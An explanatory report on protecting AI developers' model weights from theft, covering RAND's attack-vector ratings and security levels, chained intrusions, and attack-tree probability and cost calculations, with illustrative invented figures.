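# Single attack vectors and chained intrusions in the security of AI developers

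## Model weights, attack vectors and intrusion routes

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. A modern model is a neural network, made of layers of small connected processing units, and each connection has a number for its strength. When the model makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts these numbers to improve its performance, and this process repeats over billions or trillions of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The finished numbers determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without the developer's involvement.

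Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, after which there is no point in guarding a particular copy. Others keep the weights on their own servers, sell access over the internet, and have to stop people from copying the files. An intruder can try many methods, such as phishing or bribing an employee, exploiting a software flaw, or breaking into a building. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, catalogues such methods and rates each one separately, though real intruders tend to combine them.

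### Why a copy is worth stealing

Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids that time and expense but still needs chips to run the model. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure of the network before training, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

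The stolen copy also lacks the developer's controls. A product such as ChatGPT consists of models plus the software around them, and Bengio and colleagues count content filters as part of that software. Someone who runs stolen weights on their own machines can leave the filters out, and nobody monitors their requests. This is why the theft of weights worries governments as well as shareholders. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a review of leading developers' published safety policies, found that every policy it covered commits the developer to protecting the weights against more sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous.

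*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work from weights to training techniques and design know-how. It points out that a stolen weight file gives the thief a working capability at once, while a stolen training method helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. However, the method may be short enough to explain in a phone call, whereas a leading model's weights take up terabytes.

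The size of model weights helps the defender more than any of their other properties. An engineer can memorise an architecture, but terabytes of weights have to leave on a physical device or through a network, and the defender can cap how much data the network sends out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the attack vector.

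A slow transfer also gives the defender time to notice. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft on any given day, an intruder who needs *T* days escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With an illustrative daily chance of 2 percent, a hundred-day transfer would succeed about 13 percent of the time and a five-day transfer about 90 percent. The formula comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that compressing the weights first could cut the transfer from months to days. The paper's main tests used small open models, and it assumed the circumstances of the theft, so the exact figures deserve caution, but the size of the weights probably protects them less than it seems to. The paper also assumes that the intruder has already solved the separate problem of getting onto the server and gaining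 read access to the weights.

### A route in three steps

Suppose a developer keeps its weights in a guarded store on its internal network, and only a few administrators can open it. An intruder steals an ordinary employee's password and uses it to log in to that employee's laptop. The laptop has nothing to do with the weights, but the intruder obtains an administrator's credentials from it and uses them to open the weight store.

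Each of the three actions is a *step*. The complete sequence, from outside the organisation to a copy of the weights, is a *route*. An *attack vector* is the method used in a step to gain or extend access. RAND lists 38 vectors in nine categories, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the premises. The password theft would fall under social engineering if the intruder tricked the employee, or under exposed credentials if the employee had left the password where others could find it. RAND calls getting from the laptop to the administrator's credentials "expanding illegitimate access".

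An intrusion is *chained* when its route uses two or more vectors and each makes the next possible. The part of the route from the laptop to the store is *lateral movement*, which means going from one compromised system to others in the same organisation.

An intruder can often replace one step and keep the rest. If the password is useless because logging in also requires a physical security key, he might get onto the laptop through a *zero-day*, a software flaw that its vendor doesn't know about and hasn't patched, or he might bribe the employee. An intrusion that combines remote hacking with an insider's help or physical access is called *blended*. The number of substitutes an intruder has also matters. RAND argues that defending against someone with two zero-days is very different from defending against someone with fifty, who can get past monitoring software and a modest number of extra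 barriers.

The route above is invented, but RAND's collection of real cases includes several similar ones. At the Sands Hotel, intruders broke into a poorly protected test server, stole a senior systems engineer's credentials from it and used them to compromise the rest of the network. At LastPass, which makes a password manager, intruders started with an employee's personal computer, where a piece of media software lacked a patch that had been available for more than two years. They then captured the employee's password and reached the company's sensitive material. Intruders got into the retailer Target through a heating and ventilation contractor that had access to its network.

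A test server, a media program and a contractor's account would probably rank near the bottom of any list of weaknesses ordered by what an intruder can take from them directly. These cases show that chained intrusions through such weaknesses are ordinary, but they can't be used to estimate how often such chains fail, because RAND chose them as examples of attacks that worked. None of the victims was an AI developer.

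### Attackers and security levels

Attackers differ in which intrusion routes they can complete. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the size, working time and budget of a comparable team.

| Class | Comparable team | Time | Budget up to | What the team starts with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attempts |
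| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; for the insider, access but far fewer resources | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
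| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes are nested, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can. The budgets cover only the specific operation. A state agency already has tools it built for earlier targets, and RAND warns that one more attack costs such an agency much less than developing the full capability. The leading states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

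In combined intrusions, an attacker's mix of skills may matter as much as its money. RAND describes the outside teams up to OC3 as information security people. From OC4 upwards, the team also includes specialists in human intelligence and physical operations, so it can recruit an employee, enter a building and exploit software in a single operation. RAND puts well-equipped outsiders with no access in the same class, OC3, as insiders who have access and little else, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. A criminal group that pays an employee has both the equipment and the access, but there is no separate class for that combination.

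The five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, correspond to increasingly capable attackers. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, at SL2 most opportunistic professionals, at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and at SL4 most standard operations by leading state agencies. SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

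The available estimates of developers' current security are informed guesses, not measurements. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. If these estimates are about right, the leading developers do not yet have the protection that RAND thinks necessary against OC4, let alone OC5.

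### What separate ratings might miss

RAND's experts scored how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker. RAND acknowledges that rating vectors "in isolation" does not capture, among other things, the ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe vectors as "individual techniques, not complete operations" and say that a real campaign will typically chain several from different categories, in sequence or in parallel.

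RAND let the experts it interviewed allow for combinations of attack vectors when they recommended protections. The benchmarks call for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Those numbers came from rounds of consultation, and RAND used no formula to calculate the danger of a route from the scores for single vectors.

Rating attack vectors separately could misjudge the danger of combinations in either direction. Each extra step on a route must succeed and gives the defender another chance to catch the intruder, so high scores for the individual steps can make a long route look easier than it is. But the intruder needs only one route to work, and distinct vectors can often serve as independent paths to the weights, so separate scores can also understate the overall danger. RAND gives the example of a forgotten, less secure copy. If one exists, the weights can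 still be stolen however comprehensive the rest of the protection is.

One step in an intrusion can also change how difficult another is. In the hypothetical route, the attacker could not get the administrator's credentials before compromising the laptop, but could easily take them afterwards. A single score for that vector has to assume either that the laptop has been compromised or that it hasn't.

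It seems that models that represent the sequence of steps should do better than a list of ratings, which leaves the sequence out. But they require somebody to know which steps are possible, in what order, and how likely each one is given those before it. A patient state agency also may not follow the order in the model.

Several kinds of evidence bear on single and chained attacks, and none is sufficient alone. Expert ratings cover the widest range of methods, including some not publicly known to have been used against an AI developer, but they remain opinions. Formal models, chiefly attack trees and attack graphs, set out the steps to a goal in a form that analysts can use for calculations if they have credible numbers. Measurements of real networks can locate the systems that many attack routes pass through. Stage models, of which the kill chain is the best known, divide an intrusion into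 an ordered series of stages. Incident reports record which methods intruders actually combined, but they are heavily biased towards intruders who were caught. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Experiments let researchers observe a multi-step attack under controlled conditions. Market prices show what buyers will pay for software exploits, alone or in working combinations, but reveal little about the cost of a bribe or a burglary.

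## What expert ratings of single vectors measure

Each feasibility score, from 1 to 5, stands for a range of probabilities of success. A 1 means up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. Whether an analyst can use these numbers to calculate the danger of a whole route depends on how RAND arrived at them and what it counted as success.

### How the scores came about

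RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in information security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. Six were government national security staff who specialised in information security, six were prominent security experts from industry, and two specialised in insider threats. Most of the panel had therefore worked at the kind of company likely to be attacked, but probably fewer had first-hand knowledge of how a state runs such an attack.

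The list of vectors came from published literature and the interviewees' suggestions. For each suggestion, RAND's researchers looked for a real attack that had used it. If they found no public case, they still included the vector if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, as with several AI-specific vectors, or if more than one expert reported that it had been used in secret, as with a few state techniques. The vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which means recruiting, threatening or planting people.

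The experts first estimated scores, then commented on tentative ones, and finally argued with each other at in-person workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. A score that nobody challenged may therefore have had wide support or very little attention, and the published table doesn't show which.

Each published score is a rounded "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than an ordinary average, because some experts gave ranges or only verbal comments. RAND disregarded any score that evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker couldn't do something its members had already done several times. This is sensible, but it probably pushes the scores up a little, because a documented attack can show that a score is too low, and it is hard to think of public evidence that would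 show one is too high.

### What counts as success

The experts used a common set of definitions, under which each score estimates the chance that one operation by an attacker of a given class succeeds with the vector in the real world. The assumed target is an average technology company at SL1, not a leading AI developer. It has multifactor authentication, access logs, commercial security products and basic training for new employees. RAND regards SL1 as inadequate against all but the most trivial attackers. If the leading developers are around SL2 or SL3, as the available estimates suggest, most of the scores are probably too high for them. The exceptions are scores for vectors that target a specific defence, such as protected hardware, because these scores assume that the target has that defence.

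RAND counts an attack as successful if it "directly contributes to the attacker's ability to steal model weights", even if other vectors are needed to complete the theft. For example, an attacker might use a software flaw to run code on a random company device. RAND counts this as a failure if the device has no useful permissions, but as a success if it brings him closer to the weights, however far he still has to go.

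The estimate also combines three conditions. The weakness must exist at the target, the attacker must be able to exploit it, and he must be willing to do so, given the costs and risks, when the theft requires it.

Each class contains very different attackers, and the score describes whichever of them is best at the vector being rated. A note under the table refers instead to "a single arbitrary actor", which would generally mean lower scores. The fuller, best-attacker definition is probably the one to trust, since RAND gave it to the experts while they were scoring.

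Here are the scores for nine of the 38 vectors.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days found and exploited one at a time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ready access to a large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Additional, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
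| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting one's own agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks (reading signals that equipment leaks) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rating of 5 for social engineering at OC3 means that a top criminal group has a better than 80 percent chance of tricking someone at an ordinary technology company into giving it something useful, not of stealing a frontier model.

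In the bottom row, military takeover scores only 2 even for the most capable states, which have armies, presumably in part because few governments would go that far to get model weights. A low score can reflect either inability or unwillingness, and attackers could quickly become more willing if the weights became valuable enough.

The OC3 class includes both outsiders and insiders, so its column doesn't describe the abilities of a single attacker. The 4 for finding zero-days presumably reflects the outsiders. The 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems, up from 1 for OC2, probably reflects the insiders. Combining these scores assumes that outsiders are working with someone inside the company. Such partnerships exist, but the experts were not scoring them.

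### Why the scores can't be multiplied

The invented route went from a stolen password to a laptop and then to an administrator's credentials. RAND includes an attacker's ability to carry out the prerequisite attacks in its estimate, so the score of 5 for expanding illegitimate access, which covers taking the credentials, already accounts for the work of getting onto the laptop.

An analyst who multiplies the chance of stealing the password by the chance of expanding access therefore counts the password theft twice and gets a result that is too low. Either score alone is too high an estimate for the whole route, since neither step ends at the weights. A proper calculation needs the chance of each step *given* that the earlier ones worked, which the experts did not supply.

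A further difficulty is that the prerequisites depend on the route. Expanding access from a phished employee's laptop is a different task from expanding it with a bribed employee's help. Two experts with these different situations in mind would be rating different things under the same name. It is also hard for anyone to weigh the existence of a flaw, the attacker's infrastructure, every earlier step and the attacker's nerve, and report a single number from 1 to 5.

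### From scores to security levels

RAND used the scores mainly to assign defences to security levels. A defence against a vector goes into the lowest level whose corresponding attacker scores above 1. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. SL3 is also the first level whose benchmarks include an insider threat programme.

Applying the rule to the whole table puts ten vectors at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5. RAND's text mentions eight vectors that are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, while the table has nine. Either way, about three-quarters of the vectors are feasible for a criminal syndicate or an insider.

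The rule considers only whether a vector scores above 1, so it treats a 2 and a 5 the same. It also treats any chance of success up to 20 percent as low enough to leave to a higher security level. That may be reasonable for one operation against one company, but with five independent attempts at 20 percent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about two in three. A developer that stops at SL2 also has no specific protection against insiders, who RAND warns are among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

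The rule also did not determine every benchmark. Planting a portable device, such as a doctored USB cable, scores 2 even for amateurs, but the benchmarks include routine sweeps for unauthorised devices only from SL3, with more general protections at lower levels. RAND says it adapted the benchmarks in response to the experts' comments and did not follow a strict formula.

RAND accepts that its scores, which rate each vector separately, miss the skill of chaining vectors together. It says these consultations also let that skill affect the security levels indirectly, because the experts considered how protective measures interact and how many layers of them a developer needs in case some fail.

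The clearest result of this is the requirement for several independent security layers from SL3 upwards. A layer is independent if the developer believes it would remain secure even after an attacker had completely compromised all the others. Testers have to attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the review. RAND includes the requirement because an attacker may occasionally have a zero-day or a method nobody has thought of. One of these can be enough to defeat a single layer, but an attacker facing several independent layers would have to combine them.

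So the recommended protections do take some account of chained intrusions. But readers have to trust the experts' judgement about combinations, which the reply gives them no way to check. The scores don't show why a developer should have four layers against a state agency rather than three or six.

### Do the scores understate the danger?

RAND gives several reasons to think its assessments are too low. Each score covers a single operation, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts. The catalogue can include only vectors that experts know about, and states have developed new kinds of attack years or decades before others discovered them. Most intrusions by persistent, well-resourced attackers go on for years before anyone notices, so a list built from detected cases will lack some of the best methods. State agencies can also reuse tools they already have.

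Another reason is that the attacker could be the developer's own government. Most of the analysis assumes a foreign state that wants to take the weights in secret. According to RAND, a developer would have a much harder time protecting its weights if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power at home, because they could use the law as well as hackers.

Alternative routes support the same conclusion. For OC5, 20 of the 38 vectors score 5, so an attacker of that class who fails with one of them has 19 others to try. The scale also doesn't distinguish among these 20 vectors. Placing an agent among the employees gets the same score as exploiting a flaw that already has a patch, although the first may take years and the second an afternoon.

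By definition, each score covers only one step of a theft, attempted by the best attacker in its class against a victim with only basic protection. Someone who reads a score as the probability that a given operation will steal a leading developer's weights is almost certainly overestimating that probability, perhaps by a lot.

The claim that separate scores understate risk is therefore right about the chance that anybody will get the weights over several years. No single score comes close to reflecting the number of attempts and routes, so the true chance may well be higher than the scores suggest. But the scores overstate the chance that any one operation will succeed. No general correction factor converts one chance into the other, since the number and length of the routes depend on how the particular company has built its network and whom it employs.

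Some scores may be out of date. They describe feasibility in 2024, and RAND noted that the nature of seven vectors could change very rapidly: all five AI-specific vectors, social engineering, and password guessing.

### Where the experts disagreed

The table gives one number per cell and no range, but RAND describes in the text where opinions differed. The experts largely agreed about conventional hacking, the four categories covering running code, compromising credentials, and undermining or bypassing access control. They gave very different answers about supply chain attacks, physical access, human intelligence, and unusual access to data or networks. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. For the AI-specific vectors, most experts agreed that nobody knew the answer.

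This pattern makes combined attacks by states harder to judge, because an intrusion that mixes hacking with spies or burglars draws on the categories and attacker classes where the ratings are least settled. The 4 for bribery at OC4 is a compromise between experts who disagreed, though in the table it looks as firm as the 5 for social engineering.

Experts disagreed even more about protection. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others said that cutting access that far was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some thought it incredibly useful to cap how much data systems with access to the weights can send out, while others thought a cap would be both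 ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The experts found it easier to agree on which measures to include than on which contribute most to security. This matters for RAND's reply about combinations, because to judge how well a set of defences stops a chain of attacks, one has to know which defences would stop the chain, and the panel was divided on that.

### A second catalogue and a second panel

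Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for training methods and design know-how, with 44 vectors in the same nine categories. They describe 38 as carried over from the earlier work and six as new, including risks from former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and looking over someone's shoulder.

The inherited 38 vectors differ slightly from the original 38. Password guessing and model distillation (training a copy on a model's answers) are no longer on the list, while seduction and leaks through coding assistants now have their own entries. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, calls the original vectors "meaningfully distinct". The 2026 report judges distinctness partly by whether a vector needs different security measures from the others and whether professionals can clearly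 tell it apart. These are good criteria for a list of things to defend against, but the number of vectors that meet them is not a count of the ways an attacker could get in.

The second panel was smaller. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten by correspondence, and the researchers interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts rated each vector yes or no on whether it was feasible and whether a defender could mitigate it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined these ratings and converted them to a five-point scale.

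The 2026 scores look like the 2024 ones but probably measure consensus among experts more than an attack's chance of success. If every expert agrees that an attack is possible, a scale based on the share of yes votes gives it a 5, even if they all think it would work only one time in ten. Under the 2024 definitions, the same attack would get a 1. Comparing the two sets of scores cell by cell would therefore be a mistake.

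The yes-or-no method does have the advantage that the experts rated attacks and defences in the same way, so the researchers could subtract one rating from the other. They used these "gap scores" to find security levels where the defences looked too weak or too strong for the attacker, and adjusted the benchmarks accordingly. The 2024 report has no such calculation. However, the gap scores still compare two sets of opinions about single vectors.

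Some of the findings differ noticeably. In 2024, planting something harmful in the third-party code that a developer builds into its software scored 1 for amateurs. In the later exercise, software supply chain attacks scored highly for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The difference could come from the new scale, the year between the exercises, the different asset or the different participants. Only one of the twenty participants in the later exercise was listed as an expert in supply chain attacks, so the new result isn't obviously better.

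Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more explicit than their predecessors that real campaigns chain vectors together, and their comparison of weights and training methods shows why this matters. A hidden microphone in a meeting room can't carry away terabytes of weights, so for someone who wants them it is only one step in a much more complicated operation, useful perhaps for learning who has access to what. But a training method may be short enough for an engineer to explain aloud, in which case the microphone is enough to steal it. Using the microphone is equally easy in both cases, but a thief who wants the weights has to get more other things right.

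The second panel also shows how much such ratings can depend on the raters' backgrounds. Participants from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing, shielding against leaked signals and similar physical measures were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly thought these measures were essential against states. A chained intrusion can easily cross from one group's field into the other's, but neither catalogue includes ratings of such crossings.

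## Attack trees and the probability of combined routes

To assess the danger of a whole route, an analyst has to record which steps the intruder must complete and which he can replace with others. A checklist of threats leaves this out. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that STRIDE, a well-known checklist of threat types, "enumerates; it does not compose". The usual remedy is an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top. Each level below breaks a goal into smaller ones, until the analyst reaches actions simple enough to assign a number to.

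Attack trees resemble fault trees, which engineers were already using to work out how machinery might fail. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces attack trees to Weiss in 1991 and their name to Salter and colleagues in 1998, though people often credit only the security writer Bruce Schneier.

### Schneier's safe

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses opening a safe as its example. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or have it installed badly so that he can open it later. Any one of these is enough, so the top of the tree is an OR node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, he has to both listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination aloud, so eavesdropping is an AND node.

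The simplest calculation marks each basic action as possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any of its branches is, and an AND node is possible only if all of its branches are. If each action is instead given a cost, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs as much as all its branches combined.

Schneier uses made-up costs to show what an attack tree adds to a list of attacks. The cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the company pays this person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs to threaten someone for that amount instead. Looking at bribery alone would therefore overstate the security gained from the pay rise.

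The relevant branches depend on the attacker. Schneier points out that bored graduate students are unlikely to bribe or blackmail anyone, while organised criminals may be willing to risk prison. An analyst could therefore use one tree for all five of RAND's classes of operation, removing different branches for each.

### When two drawings mean the same thing

Schneier did not formally define what a tree means. Mauw and Oostdijk define it in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005) as a set of attacks, each a collection of basic actions that together achieve the goal. In the invented route to the weights, a stolen password, a zero-day or a bribed employee could each get the intruder onto the laptop, so the tree represents three attacks that share their last two actions.

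One analyst might draw the three ways onto the laptop under a single OR node, while another might draw three complete routes. Both drawings represent the same attacks, so a sound calculation should give the same answer for both.

Mauw and Oostdijk work out when an analyst can combine the values node by node, starting at the bottom of the tree. The order and grouping of the branches must not affect the result, and the AND rule must distribute over the OR rule, which means that "x and (y or z)" has the same value as "(x and y) or (x and z)". Minimum cost satisfies this because adding $5 to the cheaper of two prices gives the same result as adding $5 to both and then taking the cheaper.

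The calculated cost of defending against every attack can depend on how the tree is drawn. The defender can stop each attack by blocking whichever of its actions is cheapest to block, but has to do this for every attack. If a single $1 lock would stop two attacks, one drawing gives a total of $1, while another counts the lock twice and gives $2. According to *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), most research on measuring attack trees still follows Mauw and Oostdijk's approach.

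Their definition also leaves out the order of the actions. Order seldom affects costs, but it can greatly affect probabilities, since the chance of taking the administrator's credentials depends on whether the intruder already has the laptop. Some later versions include a node whose branches must succeed in sequence, and attack graphs, a related kind of diagram, show which actions make others possible.

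### The arithmetic of chances

Two steps are independent if success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the other. For independent steps, an AND node multiplies the chances:

P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

At an OR node the intruder fails only if every alternative fails, so the chance of success is 1 minus the product of the failure chances:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

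The table applies these rules to routes of three steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success per try. All the figures are invented.

| Invented case | Calculation | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One route, one try at each step | 0.5³ | 0.125 |
| Ten independent routes | 1 − (1 − 0.125)¹⁰ | 0.74 |
| Ten routes that share their last step | 0.5 × (1 − (1 − 0.25)¹⁰) | 0.47 |
| One route, attempted five times from the beginning | 1 − (1 − 0.125)⁵ | 0.49 |
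| One route, up to five tries at each step | (1 − 0.5⁵)³ | 0.91 |

Each of the ten routes fails seven times out of eight, but an intruder who can try them all will probably get the weights. Few people would guess this without calculating it, so experiments on how people judge such probabilities are relevant to expert ratings.

When the routes share their last step, the intruder almost always reaches it by one of them, and then has a 0.5 chance of getting through. Finding more routes can't raise his overall chance of success above 0.5.

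The last two rows both allow at most fifteen tries. They differ in that an intruder who starts over has to repeat the steps he has already completed, while one who keeps his position inside the network only has to retry the step that failed. This accounts for much of the advantage of a patient state agency that can stay hidden for years.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga explain in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) that "the probability of attack" can also refer to two quantities. One is the highest success probability of any single attack, for which an OR node takes the highest value among its branches. The other is the probability that at least one attack succeeds. For the ten independent routes, these are 0.125 and 0.74 respectively. The first suits an intruder who has one attempt and chooses the best route, and the second suits one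 who can try every route.

The probability of the most likely attack satisfies Mauw and Oostdijk's condition, but the total probability that some attack succeeds doesn't. In the example of ten routes with a shared last step, an analyst who draws that step once, above all the routes, gets 0.47. An analyst who gives each route its own copy of the step and applies the OR formula gets 0.74. The second answer is wrong because it counts the shared step as ten independent chances, when the intruder either passes it or doesn't.

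### A cheaper route that the list leaves out

Combining methods can also make a theft cheaper. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a remote team could steal the weights for $900,000, spending $600,000 to get into the internal network and $300,000 to reach and copy the weights. An insider could do it for $800,000, spending $200,000 on access and $600,000 on finishing the theft without expert hackers. If the insider provided the access and the remote team did the rest, the theft would cost $500,000.

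In a list of single-method routes, which contains these two totals, the cheapest theft costs $800,000. An attack tree that splits the theft into getting in and finishing has an OR node for each part. The cheapest way to get in is to use the insider, for $200,000, and the cheapest way to finish is to use the remote team, for $300,000. The AND node joining the two parts adds these costs, so the blended route costs $500,000. If the developer made breaking in from outside harder, raising the cost of the remote-only route to $2 million, the blended route would still cost $500,000.

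The two sides would have to find and trust each other, and the insider might report the approach. In this example, if those difficulties added more than $300,000 to the blended route, the insider-only route would be cheaper again. The minimum-cost rule also ignores the chance that an attack fails. If the blended route worked 30 percent of the time and the insider-only route 60 percent, an attacker who could keep paying for new attempts would spend an average of about $1.67 million per success on the blended route and $1.33 million on the insider-only route.

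Adding costs at an AND node is correct only if the attacker has to pay for each action separately. In *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012) give an example in which a firewall blocks outsiders, but an insider can attack with a connection to the internal network, for €100, and a colleague's login details, for €200. This attack costs €300, which is cheaper than stealing the whole server for €400. Kordy et al. ask for the attacker's minimal cost and assume that he can't reuse tools. If he can, the sum may be too high.

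An action can also serve two purposes in the same attack. A bribed administrator might both hand over a password and turn off an alarm. In an abstract example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, an attacker must achieve two subgoals. He can achieve the first with action A, which costs 3, or B, which costs 2, and the second with B or with C, which costs 4. A bottom-up calculation counts B twice and gives a minimum cost of 4, but the true minimum is 2, because he has to perform B only once.

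An analyst can correct this by tracking which actions appear in more than one place, but in a large tree this can take a lot of computation. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, although theirs often works well in practice.

### Steps that depend on each other

The formulas above assume that events are independent, as security researchers often do because it simplifies the calculations. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025), for example, gives formulas for independent events and leaves dependence to future studies.

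The steps of a real attack often affect each other. Wang, Singhal and Jajodia (2007) note in *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs* that an attacker who has used a technique once will find it easier the second time, because he has the tools and the experience. If the first step in the invented route has a 0.5 chance of success, and succeeding there raises the chances of the other two from 0.5 to 0.9, the whole route succeeds with probability 0.405 rather than 0.125. This calculation multiplies the chance of each step *given* that the earlier steps have succeeded, which RAND's scores don't provide.

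Steps can also depend on each other through something they share, such as a security team or a set of habits. Suppose half of all developers are careless and half are careful, and each step of an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 against a careless developer and 0.1 against a careful one. An analyst who doesn't know which kind a developer is would reasonably give each step a probability of 0.5. If he treated the steps as independent, he would calculate that a three-step route succeeds 0.125 of the time. The actual average is about 0.37, almost three times as high, because a developer who is careless at one step is probably careless at the others.

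For ten routes, the error is in the opposite direction. The careless developers almost certainly lose their weights and the careful ones almost certainly keep them, so the average probability of theft is about 0.50, not the 0.74 calculated by assuming independence. That assumption therefore tends to understate the risk from a single long route and overstate the risk from a large set of alternatives.

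### Failed tries and detection

The 0.91 for repeated tries assumes that failure costs the intruder nothing. Suppose instead that each failed try carries a 20 percent chance that the defender notices and shuts him out for good. After any try, the chance that he has failed but can continue is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. His chance of completing one step in up to five tries is then:

0.5 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴) ≈ 0.82

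For three steps this gives about 0.56. The figure drops to about 0.30 with a 50 percent chance of detection after each failure, and back to 0.125 if the defender catches every failure. In this invented case, good detection removes almost all the benefit of persistence without making any step harder to perform.

Detection also affects alternative routes. If the intruder's first failed attempt leads the developer to close the other nine routes, his chance is again 0.125. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) has a rule called CHOICE that comes close to this situation. As with OR, any one technique would be enough, but the attacker can attempt only one of them. An analyst therefore has to estimate how many alternatives an intruder could try before someone noticed, which is hard to know when the intruder is a state agency.

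### Where the numbers come from

The inputs are probably the weakest part of most attack-tree calculations. *strideSEA* (2025) converts verbal likelihood ratings into numbers, so "Moderate" becomes 0.5. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) divides a software flaw's standard severity score by ten, so a flaw rated 8.8 is assigned a probability of 0.88. Severity scores partly reflect how much harm a flaw could do, which has little to do with how often attempts to exploit it succeed.

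*ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that builds attack trees automatically. It gives each step a starting probability based on factors such as its category and depth in the tree, adjusts it if, for example, the step doesn't match the technology in use, and passes the results up through the AND and OR nodes. This saves the analyst work, but the starting probabilities are not measurements of how often real attempts succeed.

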